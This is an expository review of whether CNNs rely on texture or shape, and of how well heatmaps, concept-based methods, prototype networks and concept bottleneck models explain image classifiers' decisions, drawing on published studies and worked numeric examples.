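In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ali Kayyam argues that texture bias comes from the design of CNNs and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. His presentation, *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), gives two main reasons. Small receptive fields favour local statistics over long-range structure, and pooling discards the spatial relations that define a whole shape. He thinks training on altered images changes a network's behaviour but not this mechanism, and he calls for designs with feedback connections or an explicit representation of parts and wholes.

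Kayyam trained networks on 5,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, which showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots. The objects varied in size and position, and either shape or texture was enough to identify the label. Unlike in the original cue-conflict images, the texture stayed inside the object, so the background could not give it an advantage. To test the networks, he swapped the textures, filled the whole image with texture to remove the shape, or removed only the texture.

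The networks included a CNN, a vision transformer and a fully connected network. All of them did almost perfectly when shape and texture agreed. When the two conflicted, their answers followed the texture, and they recognised texture alone better than shape alone. The fully connected network has no small receptive fields and no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, so, as Kayyam notes, any reliance on texture must come from the data. If the data are enough to produce the preference in that network, the CNN's preference is not evidence that convolution causes it.

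The images may also make texture the easier cue. A circle covers about 79% of a square of the same width, so the two outlines differ only in the corners, while stripes and dots differ all over the object. On Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues' account, a network of any architecture should prefer the cue with the larger area. Testing fainter textures or more distinctive outlines would show whether the preference can be reversed. The comparison of single cues is also uneven, because the texture-only images contain more texture than any training image. Kayyam acknowledges that it is much harder to remove shape and keep texture than to remove texture and keep shape.

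He also tested a CNN that keeps only some of its activations. With the same data and loss, it relied more on shape than the ordinary CNN did, so architecture can affect the preference. The difference disappeared on textured versions of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, which suggests that the preference also depends on the images.

ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 62% with altered colours, blur, noise and larger crops, and to 90% with developmental training, which conflicts with the claim that augmentation cannot help. Better training recipes also made it more sensitive to shape on the separate cues that Kim and colleagues used. Adding more photographs like those in ImageNet may not help, because texture would remain just as useful in them.

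Kayyam has a better case if "shape" means the arrangement of the whole object. The abstract of his paper, *Position*, argues that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments. This is consistent with two results: BagNets succeeded on repainted pictures, and shape-biased ResNets still did poorly on the anagram test by Doshi and colleagues. The way a transformer represents position also made a large difference on that test. Architecture does seem to affect how well a network uses arrangement, and in a BagNet it sets a limit that no training data can overcome.

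A standard ResNet-50 has no such limit, since its last units can receive information from the whole image. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found that shape bias generally rises with accuracy but varies considerably between architecture families. But as Kim and colleagues point out, CNNs and transformers usually also differ in their augmentation. Comparing ResNet-50 with existing transformers therefore does not settle how much convolution holds it back. A fair test would train a CNN and a transformer on the same images, with the same augmentation and a task that cannot be solved from fragments.

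## What does a heatmap show, and what does it leave out?

A network's training may explain why it generally relies on texture or background, but not which cue produced its answer for a particular photograph. A common way to find out is to make a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which colours image regions by their estimated influence on the prediction.

### Covering the image piece by piece

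The simplest kind is an occlusion map. A program covers one patch of the image, runs the network again and records how far the result for the class falls:

influence of patch p = f꜀(x) − f꜀(x with p covered),

where f꜀(x) is the probability that the network gives class c for image x. Suppose that a network gives "cow" a probability of 0.90 for a whole photograph, 0.30 with the head covered and 0.89 with a patch of sky covered. The head then gets an influence of 0.60 and the patch of sky 0.01. The program does this for every patch and colours the patches accordingly.

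An occlusion map is made by covering parts of the image, so it measures real changes in the network's answer. But a black square also adds a colour and four straight edges, which can affect the answer on their own, as the lines between shuffled tiles did. Many methods therefore blur the patch heavily instead of blacking it out.

Covering one patch at a time, like suppressing one cue at a time, can miss regions that are each sufficient alone, such as a bird's head and its wing. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for such regions by dividing each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 49 patches. They then searched for small sets that were enough for a VGG network to keep at least 90% of its original confidence when everything else was hidden.

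For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, which is about a fifth of the area. In at least 18% of the images, the most thorough search found two or more sufficient sets with no patch in common, so a single heatmap shows only part of what the network could use for these images. The paper also gives an average of nearly two sets per image, which is hard to reconcile with the 18% figure.

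### Grad-CAM

An occlusion map requires a separate run of the network for every patch. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, needs only one run and one calculation of slopes. It usually starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer:

αₖ = (1 / N) × Σₚ ∂y꜀ / ∂Aₖ(p),

heat(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(p)).

Here Aₖ(p) is the response of filter k at position p, N is the number of positions, and y꜀ is the score for class c. The slope ∂y꜀ / ∂Aₖ(p) is the rate at which the class score would rise if that response increased slightly. Each filter's weight, αₖ, is the average of its slopes over all positions. At each position, Grad-CAM multiplies the filters' responses by their weights and adds them up. It then sets negative totals to zero, so the map shows only evidence for the class.

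Suppose one filter has a weight of 2 and responses of 3, 0, 1 and 0 at four positions, and another has a weight of −1 and responses of 0, 2, 0 and 1 at the same positions. The weighted totals are 6, −2, 2 and −1. Setting the negative totals to zero gives a heatmap of 6, 0, 2 and 0.

In ResNet-50, the class score is a weighted sum of the filters' average responses, so each filter's slope is the same at every position. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative totals, the totals for all positions add up to the class score, apart from any constant that the final layer adds. At that stage, the map correctly divides the score among the positions of the last feature maps.

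A heatmap computed from a network's last feature maps shows location very coarsely. In ResNet-50 these maps have 7 by 7 positions, so each value corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. To lay the heatmap over the photograph, a program enlarges it and blends neighbouring values, and the smooth colours make it look more precise than it is. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) enlarged maps of 14 by 14 values to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which spreads each value over a square about 73 pixels wide.

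Each position in the last layer's feature maps responds to a large area of the photograph, called its receptive field, so heat over a cow's head may depend partly on pixels elsewhere.

### Snow behind a husky and a tag on a horse

Even a coarse heatmap can reveal a cue that occupies its own part of the image. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately made a bad classifier to test whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

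The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing which parts of each image had supported the prediction. These explanations came from LIME, which hides different combinations of image segments and fits a weighted sum to the resulting predictions.

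| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations evidently helped, though the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without them. The task was also easy for a heatmap, because snow is visible, has a name and lies outside the animal. Almost half of the students had thought of snow without the explanations.

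Researchers call a classifier that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to respond to his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and failed when he could not see their faces.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case that nobody had planted. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a CNN, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises hand-designed local features and is not a neural network. On horses, the two did about equally well, with average precisions of 82% and 80%. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images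 with a horse above images without one.)

The researchers made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. The CNN's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

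The researchers formed a hypothesis from the heatmap and tested it by editing the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the same classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag from the horse photograph hardly changed the CNN's answer, so the CNN in this well-known example did not rely on the tag.

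But the CNN also relied on a shortcut. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had extended the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue, which the CNN used as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its output. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only after a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity and revealed a separate cluster for aeroplanes. Each heatmap had marked the border, but a person looking at one at a time had no particular reason to think it mattered.

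In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on artificial cues, then tested whether heatmaps and other explanations could reveal a cue to a user who did not know what it was. This is a much harder task than the one the students had in the husky study. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heatmaps also made a network appear to rely on a spurious cue when it did not.

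### Two classifiers with the same map

A heatmap can be completely accurate and still fail to separate two cues in the same region. Suppose two classifiers score an image for "cow" by adding up evidence from the outline, the coat and the grass. The first gives them weights of 1, 3 and 2, and the second gives them weights of 3, 1 and 2. Both answer "cow" if the total is above 2.5.

For a whole cow on grass, both classifiers score 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. Covering the cow removes the outline and the coat together, which lowers each score by 4 points. Covering the grass lowers each by 2. Their region maps are therefore identical, with the cow twice as important as the grass. The difference between the classifiers appears only when the outline and the coat are separated.

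| Evidence in the image | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, coat and grass | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Outline and coat | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Grass | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Coat and grass | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Coat | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The first classifier would label a cowhide rug on a wooden floor "cow", and the second would not. Both maps are faithful to what the classifiers computed, because they correctly show how much each region contributed. But someone who concluded from the heat on the cow that the classifier had recognised the animal's shape would be right only about the second.

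A finer heatmap can sometimes help separate outline from texture. If a network responds to the middle of a cow's flank, far from the animal's edge, the outline is unlikely to explain the response. But outline and texture meet at the edge of the animal, so a response there could be to either, and fur has small edges of its own. Covering only the coat does not cleanly remove the texture, because it also creates a new boundary inside the animal.

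Real photographs pose the same problem. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, which a network might recognise by its round shape, its dimples or something else. A heatmap highlights the ball in each case, so the paper argues for methods that also name what a network responds to within a region.

Lapuschkin and colleagues seem to conclude more than their maps support when they compare the two classifiers on boats. The Fisher vector classifier's heat was mostly on the water, and the CNN's was on the boat. For a shipwreck on land, the CNN's map still showed positive evidence along the wreck's outline, while the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane". They conclude that the CNN recognises boats by their silhouette, as a person would. The comparison is good evidence that the CNN did not need the water, but heat along an outline could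 come from many short pieces of edge, each of which would also count as evidence in a jumbled picture. VGG-19 similarly labelled silhouettes correctly although their parts were in the wrong places.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a heatmap cannot assign contrast or lighting to particular pixels, because these are properties of the whole image. If a network misses a horse because the photograph is too dark, the heatmap may still highlight the legs, since they provide what little evidence of a horse there is.

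### Heat where the network cannot use the image

Heatmaps can also highlight the wrong region. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2025), built a network that could not use the bottom of its input and checked whether Grad-CAM would highlight anything there. They started from VGG16, in which the layer after the last feature maps has a separate weight for every filter at every position. They permanently set the weights for the lower positions to zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the answer. The correct label was still among the network's top five for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

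The researchers then made images with two objects of the same class, one in the usable part and one at the bottom. Grad-CAM often highlighted both, although only the upper one could have contributed to the answer.

The error comes from averaging. Suppose a filter responds with strength 4 at both the top and the bottom, and the next layer multiplies the top response by 1 and the bottom one by 0. The true contributions are 4 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the slopes, (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and multiplies both responses by the result, which gives a heat of 2 at each position. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies each response by the slope at its own position and gives the correct 4 and 0.

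The researchers measured the error by dividing the strength of the heat in the unusable strip by that of the whole map, where strength is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Grad-CAM averaged about 0.23 on stacked photographs and 0.22 on generated images. These scores are not shares of the total heat. A map with equal heat everywhere would score √0.24, or about 0.49, so Grad-CAM put less heat in the strip than such a map would, but the correct amount is none. Of the eight related methods the researchers tested, only HiResCAM scored zero.

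This error does not affect Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50's last layer, because global average pooling gives every position the same weight. It can affect VGG networks and any others that treat positions differently after the chosen layer. The network in the experiment was an extreme case, but a normal VGG network also gives some positions more weight than others.

Grad-CAM makes this error even though it passes a well-known test of heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and making the heatmap again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned, however reasonable it looks. Some methods failed, but Grad-CAM passed, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. Passing shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that the heat is in the right place.

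### What people notice in a heatmap

People have to infer the network's reasons from the coloured regions. Alqaraawi and colleagues studied which reasons people infer. They asked 64 participants with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants first saw 12 similar ones, including successes and failures, along with the network's result for each. Half also saw LRP heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw one for the photograph they were asked about.

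Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. The researchers separated features on or near the animal that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, outline and fur, from general attributes, such as background, colour and image quality. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features people named were of the first kind, compared with 54.6% without. For horses, people who had seen the maps mentioned legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and background and colour less often.

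The maps clearly changed what people noticed, but the study cannot show whether their explanations became more accurate, because nobody had independently established which features the network used. Background and colour are known to affect CNNs, so people who stop considering them may end up with a worse explanation. Naming the legs or the outline also goes beyond what the map shows. When the heat is on a horse's leg, "leg", "outline" and "fur" all fit, and people tend to choose a feature that would give a person good reason to say "horse". The explanation is then plausible, meaning it looks reasonable to people, whether or not it is faithful.

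The maps only slightly improved people's predictions of the network's answers. People who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, a difference of less than one photograph in 14. Across both groups, people predicted correctly for 79.4% of the photographs in which the network found the animal, but for only 36.7% of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%.

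Heatmaps make it especially hard to explain why a network missed an object. A map for "horse" highlights the evidence for a horse, and when the network fails to find one, there is usually little to highlight. The map cannot mark the feature whose absence caused the failure. A person might explain that the horse's head is hidden behind a fence, but a reader couldn't learn that from a nearly blank map.

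### Looking at the same place

A heatmap that highlights the regions people look at does not necessarily mean that the network and the people recognise the object in the same way. Müller and colleagues directly compared a ResNet-152 trained to recognise scenes with 25 people, using 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. They recorded eye movements first while the participants categorised each photograph, and then while they deliberately looked at the most relevant areas. Finally, the participants drew a line around the most relevant area.

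The researchers kept the 5% of each photograph with the most human attention and the 5% with the most Grad-CAM heat. The table shows what share of these two areas overlapped. If two areas of this size were placed at random, that share would average about 0.05.

| Type of photograph | Ordinary gaze | Deliberate gaze | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (lighthouse, windmill) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
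| Indoor scenes (office, dining room) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Landscapes (desert, wheat field) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The overlap was highest when a single object determined the label. We would expect this if people and the network each used some feature of the lighthouse. People might recognise it by its tall outline and the network by its painted stripes, and both would still produce a map centred on the tower. Müller and colleagues also note that attention maps can show where people or CNNs attend but not how they use what is there. In the example of the two cow classifiers, a person's drawing of the cow would overlap equally with both maps, even though one classifier relies mainly on the coat and the other on the outline.

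The results also depend on the measure. When the researchers correlated the complete maps instead of comparing the top 5%, the type of photograph made no significant difference. Across the three types, the correlation with Grad-CAM was 0.52 to 0.55 for drawings and 0.24 to 0.33 for eye movements.

Low overlap is just as hard to interpret. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues list three possible causes: the network may use unsuitable areas, the heatmap may not show the areas the network used, or people may be wrong about which areas matter.

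Eye movements are an imperfect record of what people use to identify a scene, because they can recognise it at a glance, before they move their eyes. People also tend to look at the centre of a picture and at conspicuous objects, such as boats near a lighthouse, even if these do not determine the label. A network's heatmap differs from a record of eye movements because a CNN applies its filters to the whole image, so the network has processed even the areas without heat, but they did not support its answer.

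Drawings avoid the biases of eye movements but depend on which parts of an image people believe they use. Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe an experiment in which people ranked segments of a scene by their relevance to its label. They ranked the main object first and neglected its surroundings. A second group then tried to identify the scenes from a growing number of segments, and needed fewer when the segments were added in the network's order than in the first group's. The network's ranking included more of the surroundings, which evidently helped the second group even though the first had not considered them important.

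## Can an explanation name the parts and properties a network used?

A heatmap that highlights a cow doesn't show whether the network responded to its outline or its coat. Several methods try to name what the network used, such as "head", "striped" or "snow". Some look for the named thing inside a trained network, some hide it in the image, and others build the network to use named concepts or visible examples. With all of these methods, the network may be responding to something else that usually appears with the named thing.

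### Filters that respond to parts

The simplest explanation of this kind would be that a certain filter detects wheels and that it raised the score for "bicycle". That requires the network to contain wheel detectors. In a study by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, human judges matched only 7% of AlexNet's filters to a part. The researchers also tested how many of 105 parts the filters could find, using photographs of 16 kinds of object in which people had marked the parts.

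They made parts much easier for the filters to detect. They used a version of AlexNet with further training in locating objects, cropped each photograph to the object, and tested on photographs from the training set. For every filter and part, they trained a small add-on that moved and resized the area of the filter's response to fit the part. They also searched for the combination of filters that found each part best. They counted a part as present in the network if the best combination reached an average precision of 30%.

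By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts were present. Bicycle wheels, cat heads and horse torsos scored well, while horse ears scored only about 7%. Under a more lenient standard, which required the filters to detect at least half of the examples and ignored false alarms, 71 parts were present. Many filters therefore respond to a part but also to other things.

Even the figure of 34 may be too high for large parts. A single first-layer filter, which covers 11 by 11 pixels and can detect little more than an edge or a colour, reached 73% for the body of a bottle and 49% for the torso of a horse. In a photograph cropped to a bottle, the body is always in roughly the same place, so the add-on could draw a suitable box around almost any response. The results for smaller parts, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, are more convincing.

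The human judges were more lenient and counted 59 of the 105 parts as present. They saw only the ten images in each class that a filter responded to most strongly, so they could not see what else it responded to. One filter seemed to detect the wheels of cars, the legs of cows and the paws of cats. The researchers suggest that it may respond to something more general that people are not aware of. An explanation that called it a wheel detector would look correct if it were checked only on photographs of cars.

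To find out which filters mattered, the researchers set each filter's responses to zero and measured how far the class score fell. Removing the nine or so most important filters for a class at once lowered the average score by 48.6 points, from 69.2 to 20.6. Removing all the others, about 247 filters, lowered it by 28.8 points. Of the important filters, 40% matched a part, 30% matched something else that people could describe (mostly a fragment of a part or several parts together), 4% matched the background, and 18% matched nothing. A list of the most important filters could therefore account for much of a class score, but some of those filters could not be named.

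*Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues, automated the naming. Their program compares the area where a unit responds most strongly with areas people have labelled, for example, as "tree", "striped" or "wheel". If the overlap is more than 4% of the total area they cover together, the unit gets the name of the concept that fits best. In later work, Bau and colleagues also switched units off to measure their effect on the network's answer. Dibitonto and colleagues cite Bau and colleagues' finding that networks trained on scenes develop units for trees, although they were not trained to recognise trees.

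An overlap of 4% is a low threshold, and the program can use only the names in its dataset. It also examines one unit at a time, so it can miss a concept that the network spreads over many units.

### A direction for "striped"

Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues addressed this last problem with TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). TCAV represents a concept by a direction in a layer's activations, so that any number of units can contribute to it. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user does the following:

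1. Collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, and record the network's activations for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, points from "random" towards "striped".
3. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate whether the score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly along v.
4. Report the share of photographs for which it would rise.

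If g(x) is the list of slopes of the class score with respect to the activations for photograph x, then

TCAV score = (number of class photographs with g(x) · v > 0) / (number of class photographs).

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each product. Suppose the products for three photographs of golf balls are 5, 4 and 6 with "dimples" and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 with "grass". Both concepts then score 100%, although the network's golf-ball score is about forty times as sensitive to dimples. De Santis and colleagues point out this weakness and add that TCAV gives one result for a whole class. It cannot explain a single answer or locate the concept in a photograph.

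The researchers tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on letter tags they could control. They trained five small CNNs to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with tags added to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training photographs. Zebras got a "Z" in a purple square, taxis a "T" and cucumbers a "C". They then tested the networks on photographs with the wrong tags. If a network classified a cucumber tagged "T" as a taxi, the tag must have mattered more to the classification than the cucumber.

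Wrong tags caused more errors in networks that had trained on more tagged photographs, but TCAV scores barely reflected this difference. For the networks trained with tags, the scores were high for both the tags and the objects, even where a network clearly relied more on one than the other.

The researchers' own method, Visual-TCAV, estimates how much a concept contributes to a particular answer. It divides the class score among the positions and filters of a layer, then adds up the shares of the filters associated with the concept at the positions where the concept appears. In the experiment with tags, its estimates largely followed the networks' errors. When an ImageNet network labelled an ox "dalmatian", the method attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to the concept "spotted", a possible explanation for the error.

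The estimates for different concepts do not add up to the whole score, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap. A user therefore cannot subtract the estimates from the score to see how much remains unexplained, and an important concept that nobody tested goes unnoticed.

The network trained only on tagged photographs had learned to classify an image as a zebra whenever it had no "C" or "T" tag, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly found that the "Z" tag contributed almost nothing. But the classification depended on the absence of the other two tags, which no list of concepts found in the image can express.

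Concept relevance propagation doesn't require a predefined list of concepts. Reduan Achtibat, Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues describe it in *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through concept relevance propagation* (2023). It extends the heatmap method LRP by passing the class score backwards through only one chosen filter, which gives each filter its own heatmap. It also collects the training images in which that filter contributed most to the class score, which is more informative than collecting those in which it responded most strongly.

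A person still has to look at these images and decide what they have in common. For the filter that responds to wheels, legs and paws, that decision would depend on which images the person saw.

### Hiding one part at a time

HOLMES, the method by Dibitonto and colleagues, combines a list of the object's parts with an intervention on the image:

1. Look up the parts of the predicted object in an outside knowledge base. Keep large parts, such as a cat's head, and discard parts within them, such as its whiskers.
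2. Collect pictures of each part, either from annotated photographs or by searching the web for phrases such as "sorrel head" (a sorrel is a chestnut horse). Remove duplicates and pictures that look out of place.
3. Keep the original network's convolutional layers unchanged and train a new classifier on their output to tell the parts apart.
4. Use Grad-CAM on the new classifier to find each part in the photograph. Cover the 17% of pixels with the most heat in grey, then run the original network again.
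5. Report a part if covering it lowers the original class score by more than 10% and the new classifier can identify that part reliably.

The researchers applied HOLMES to VGG16 with two sets of photographs. In the table, F1 measures how well the new classifiers distinguished the parts, and a score of 1 means no errors.

| | PASCAL-Part | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 13 | 81 |
| Parts per class, roughly | 4 | 7 |
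| Source of part pictures | Annotated photographs | Web search |
| Average F1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average drop in confidence after hiding one part | 49% | 42% |
| Average drop for the most important part | 82% | 73% |

Hiding one part roughly halved the network's confidence. On ImageNet, the average drop from hiding the most important part ranged from 23% for zebras to 95% for Persian cats.

Success in the third step shows that VGG16's features contain enough information to distinguish a head from a leg, but not that the original classifier uses it. Dibitonto and colleagues assume that characteristic parts help identify the whole object, which is reasonable but is also what the explanation is supposed to establish. The fourth step tests this assumption more directly by measuring the original network's answer.

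That test depends on covering the right pixels, and HOLMES does so only roughly. It always covers 17% of the image, whether the part is a torso or a tail. The researchers acknowledge that the areas for neighbouring parts, such as a horse's legs and hooves, can be almost the same, and that the area for legs may include some grass. On PASCAL-Part, a random pixel inside the part's true box had more heat than a random pixel outside it 74% of the time, compared with 66% for an ordinary Grad-CAM map of the whole object. In networks like VGG16, Grad-CAM can also put heat on areas of the image that the classifier doesn't use.

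A larger problem is that even a perfectly placed mask can't show whether the network recognised a head or only the fur on it. Suppose a network recognises cats only by adding up fur, and half of the visible fur in a photograph is on the head. Hiding the head halves the score, so HOLMES reports "head". The head's pixels did matter, but a reader would take the report to mean that the network recognised a head. The score would drop by the same amount if someone had replaced the head with fur from the cat's back before HOLMES covered that area.

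The low figure for zebras fits this concern. Hiding a zebra's head leaves stripes on the neck, body and legs, and stripes can be enough for the label. The figure could also be low because the network recognizes several parts of a zebra, any one of which is enough. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could remove the stripes from the head but leave it in place, or replace the head with a striped patch.

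The researchers also did not compare the average drops with those from hiding other areas of the same size on the same animal. They did combine the part maps into one heatmap, and hiding image regions in the heatmap's order lowered confidence much faster than hiding them in random order. But ordinary Grad-CAM, which names no parts, did about as well on this test, so the result supports the choice of regions and not the names.

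Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had hidden parts more precisely, by blacking out their exact outlines. Heads mattered most for cats, and torsos mattered a lot for horses and cows. The researchers suggest this is because people often photograph pets in close-ups that leave out the body. But a part's importance also correlated strongly with its size (0.87). Larger parts contain more fur, colour and contour, so some of the difference in importance may come from how much was hidden.

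### Networks that compare patches with examples

Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues took a different approach in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Instead of explaining a finished network, they built one, ProtoPNet, that has to classify by comparison. It learns a small set of prototypes for each class, each of which corresponds to a patch of a training photograph. To label a new bird, it compares every position in its last feature maps with every prototype. The similarity is

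s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where d is the distance between the two lists of activations and ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match gives log(10,000), or about 9.2, while a squared distance of 1 gives only about 0.7. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and a weighted sum of these is the class score.

An explanation consists of pairs of patches. It might show the head of the new bird beside the head of a training bird, along with how much their similarity added to the score. The network calculates its answer from these similarities, which is an advantage over HOLMES, where the part classifier is added later.

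But the explanation does not say in what respect the patches are alike. Two heads may match because both are red, because both have a hooked beak, or because the feathers have the same texture. Meike Nauta, Annemarie Jutte and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, tested this by changing one property of the image at a time. They altered its hue, saturation, contrast, texture or shape and measured how far the similarity to a prototype fell:

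importance of property = s(original image) − s(image with the property changed).

This calculation shows which properties mattered in a prototype's match with a single image. Averaging the results over many images shows which properties usually matter for that prototype.

The measurements often agreed with what people would expect from looking at a prototype. Some prototypes were misleading, however, because the property that stands out to a person was not the one that affected the similarity. Two prototypes that look alike could also depend on different properties, and a person who sees only the patches could not tell.

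As in the cue-suppression tests, the changes are not equally strong, so a large number for "texture" and a small one for "shape" may partly reflect how much of each the researchers removed.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Adrian Hoffmann, Claudio Fanconi and colleagues (2021) identified a more basic problem. ProtoPNet measures similarity between activations, and two patches can have similar activations without looking alike. The researchers added noise to photographs, as in an adversarial example, that was too faint to change how the bird looked. ProtoPNet's explanation then matched a prototype of one part of a bird to a patch that showed something quite different.

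Noise designed to confuse a bird classifier may be rare in practice, so in a second experiment the researchers used JPEG compression, which ordinary cameras and websites apply. Compression also affected the similarities, although people hardly notice its traces. A compressed and an uncompressed photograph of the same bird can therefore get different explanations.

ProtoPNet thus has the same problem with invisible patterns as the convolutional layers that supply its activations. Those layers have large receptive fields, so the comparison may also depend on more of the image than the small patch shown in the explanation.

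### Predicting named concepts first

People choose and name the concepts in a concept bottleneck model before training it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues trained networks that predict in two stages. The first stage predicts the chosen concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. The second predicts the species from those concepts alone. A user can read the predicted concepts and correct mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts a black wing, the user can change it to "brown", and the second stage recalculates the species.

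The named concepts may not be the real reasons for the label, even though the second stage receives nothing else. It usually receives them as probabilities, which can carry information not described by the concepts' names. Suppose that ducks and gulls share all the listed concepts, including webbed feet. If the first stage gives "webbed feet" a probability of 0.91 for most ducks and 0.97 for most gulls, the second stage can separate them with a cutoff at 0.94. The explanation would list webbed feet for both birds, but the real reason for the label would be whatever caused the difference in probability.

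Researchers call this leakage. Anita Mahinpei, Justin Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They gave a model for handwritten digits only two concepts, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. The model then had to tell odd digits from even ones on images with no fours or fives. Every image should have had the same description, "not a four and not a five". The model still did clearly better than chance, so its probabilities for the two concepts must have contained other information about the digits.

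Rounding each probability to yes or no blocks this route. It can also reduce accuracy, because the model loses whatever the list of concepts left out. The drop in accuracy gives some idea of how much the original accuracy depended on things without a name.

Rounding also doesn't change how the first stage recognises the concepts, which is a second problem. Andrei Margeloiu, Matthew Ashman and colleagues made heatmaps for individual concepts in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) and found that the heatmaps often did not mark the corresponding part of the bird. Heatmaps have their own faults, but this result is easy to explain. If nearly every bird with webbed feet in the training set stands in water, the first stage can predict "webbed feet" from the water. It can also recognise the species and infer the feet from that.

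A bottleneck therefore guarantees that the second stage used a number called "webbed feet". The number itself may have nothing to do with feet, so the earlier question about what a label is based on applies to the concept too. When a user corrects the number, the predicted species still changes sensibly, which makes the name seem more reliable than it is.

### Searching for words that raise the score

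The methods described so far need a list of concepts, a set of example pictures or a specially built network. Two newer methods use language models and image generators to search for words that name the parts and properties.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a whole class without using any photographs from the training data. A language model fills the gaps in a short sentence, an image generator draws the result, and the classifier scores the picture. The program then traces the gradient of the score back through all three models and adjusts the input that steers the language model, so that it chooses words whose pictures score higher. To report on a class, the program makes 50 high-scoring pictures. A vision-language model captions each one, and a second copy of that model summarises the captions.

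In one example, the researchers examined a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. They looked at the five units most active for the class "dog sled" in the last layer before the scores, and none of the five features contained a sled. Annotators for an earlier dataset had also judged all five units spurious, so the description does not rest on the generated pictures alone.

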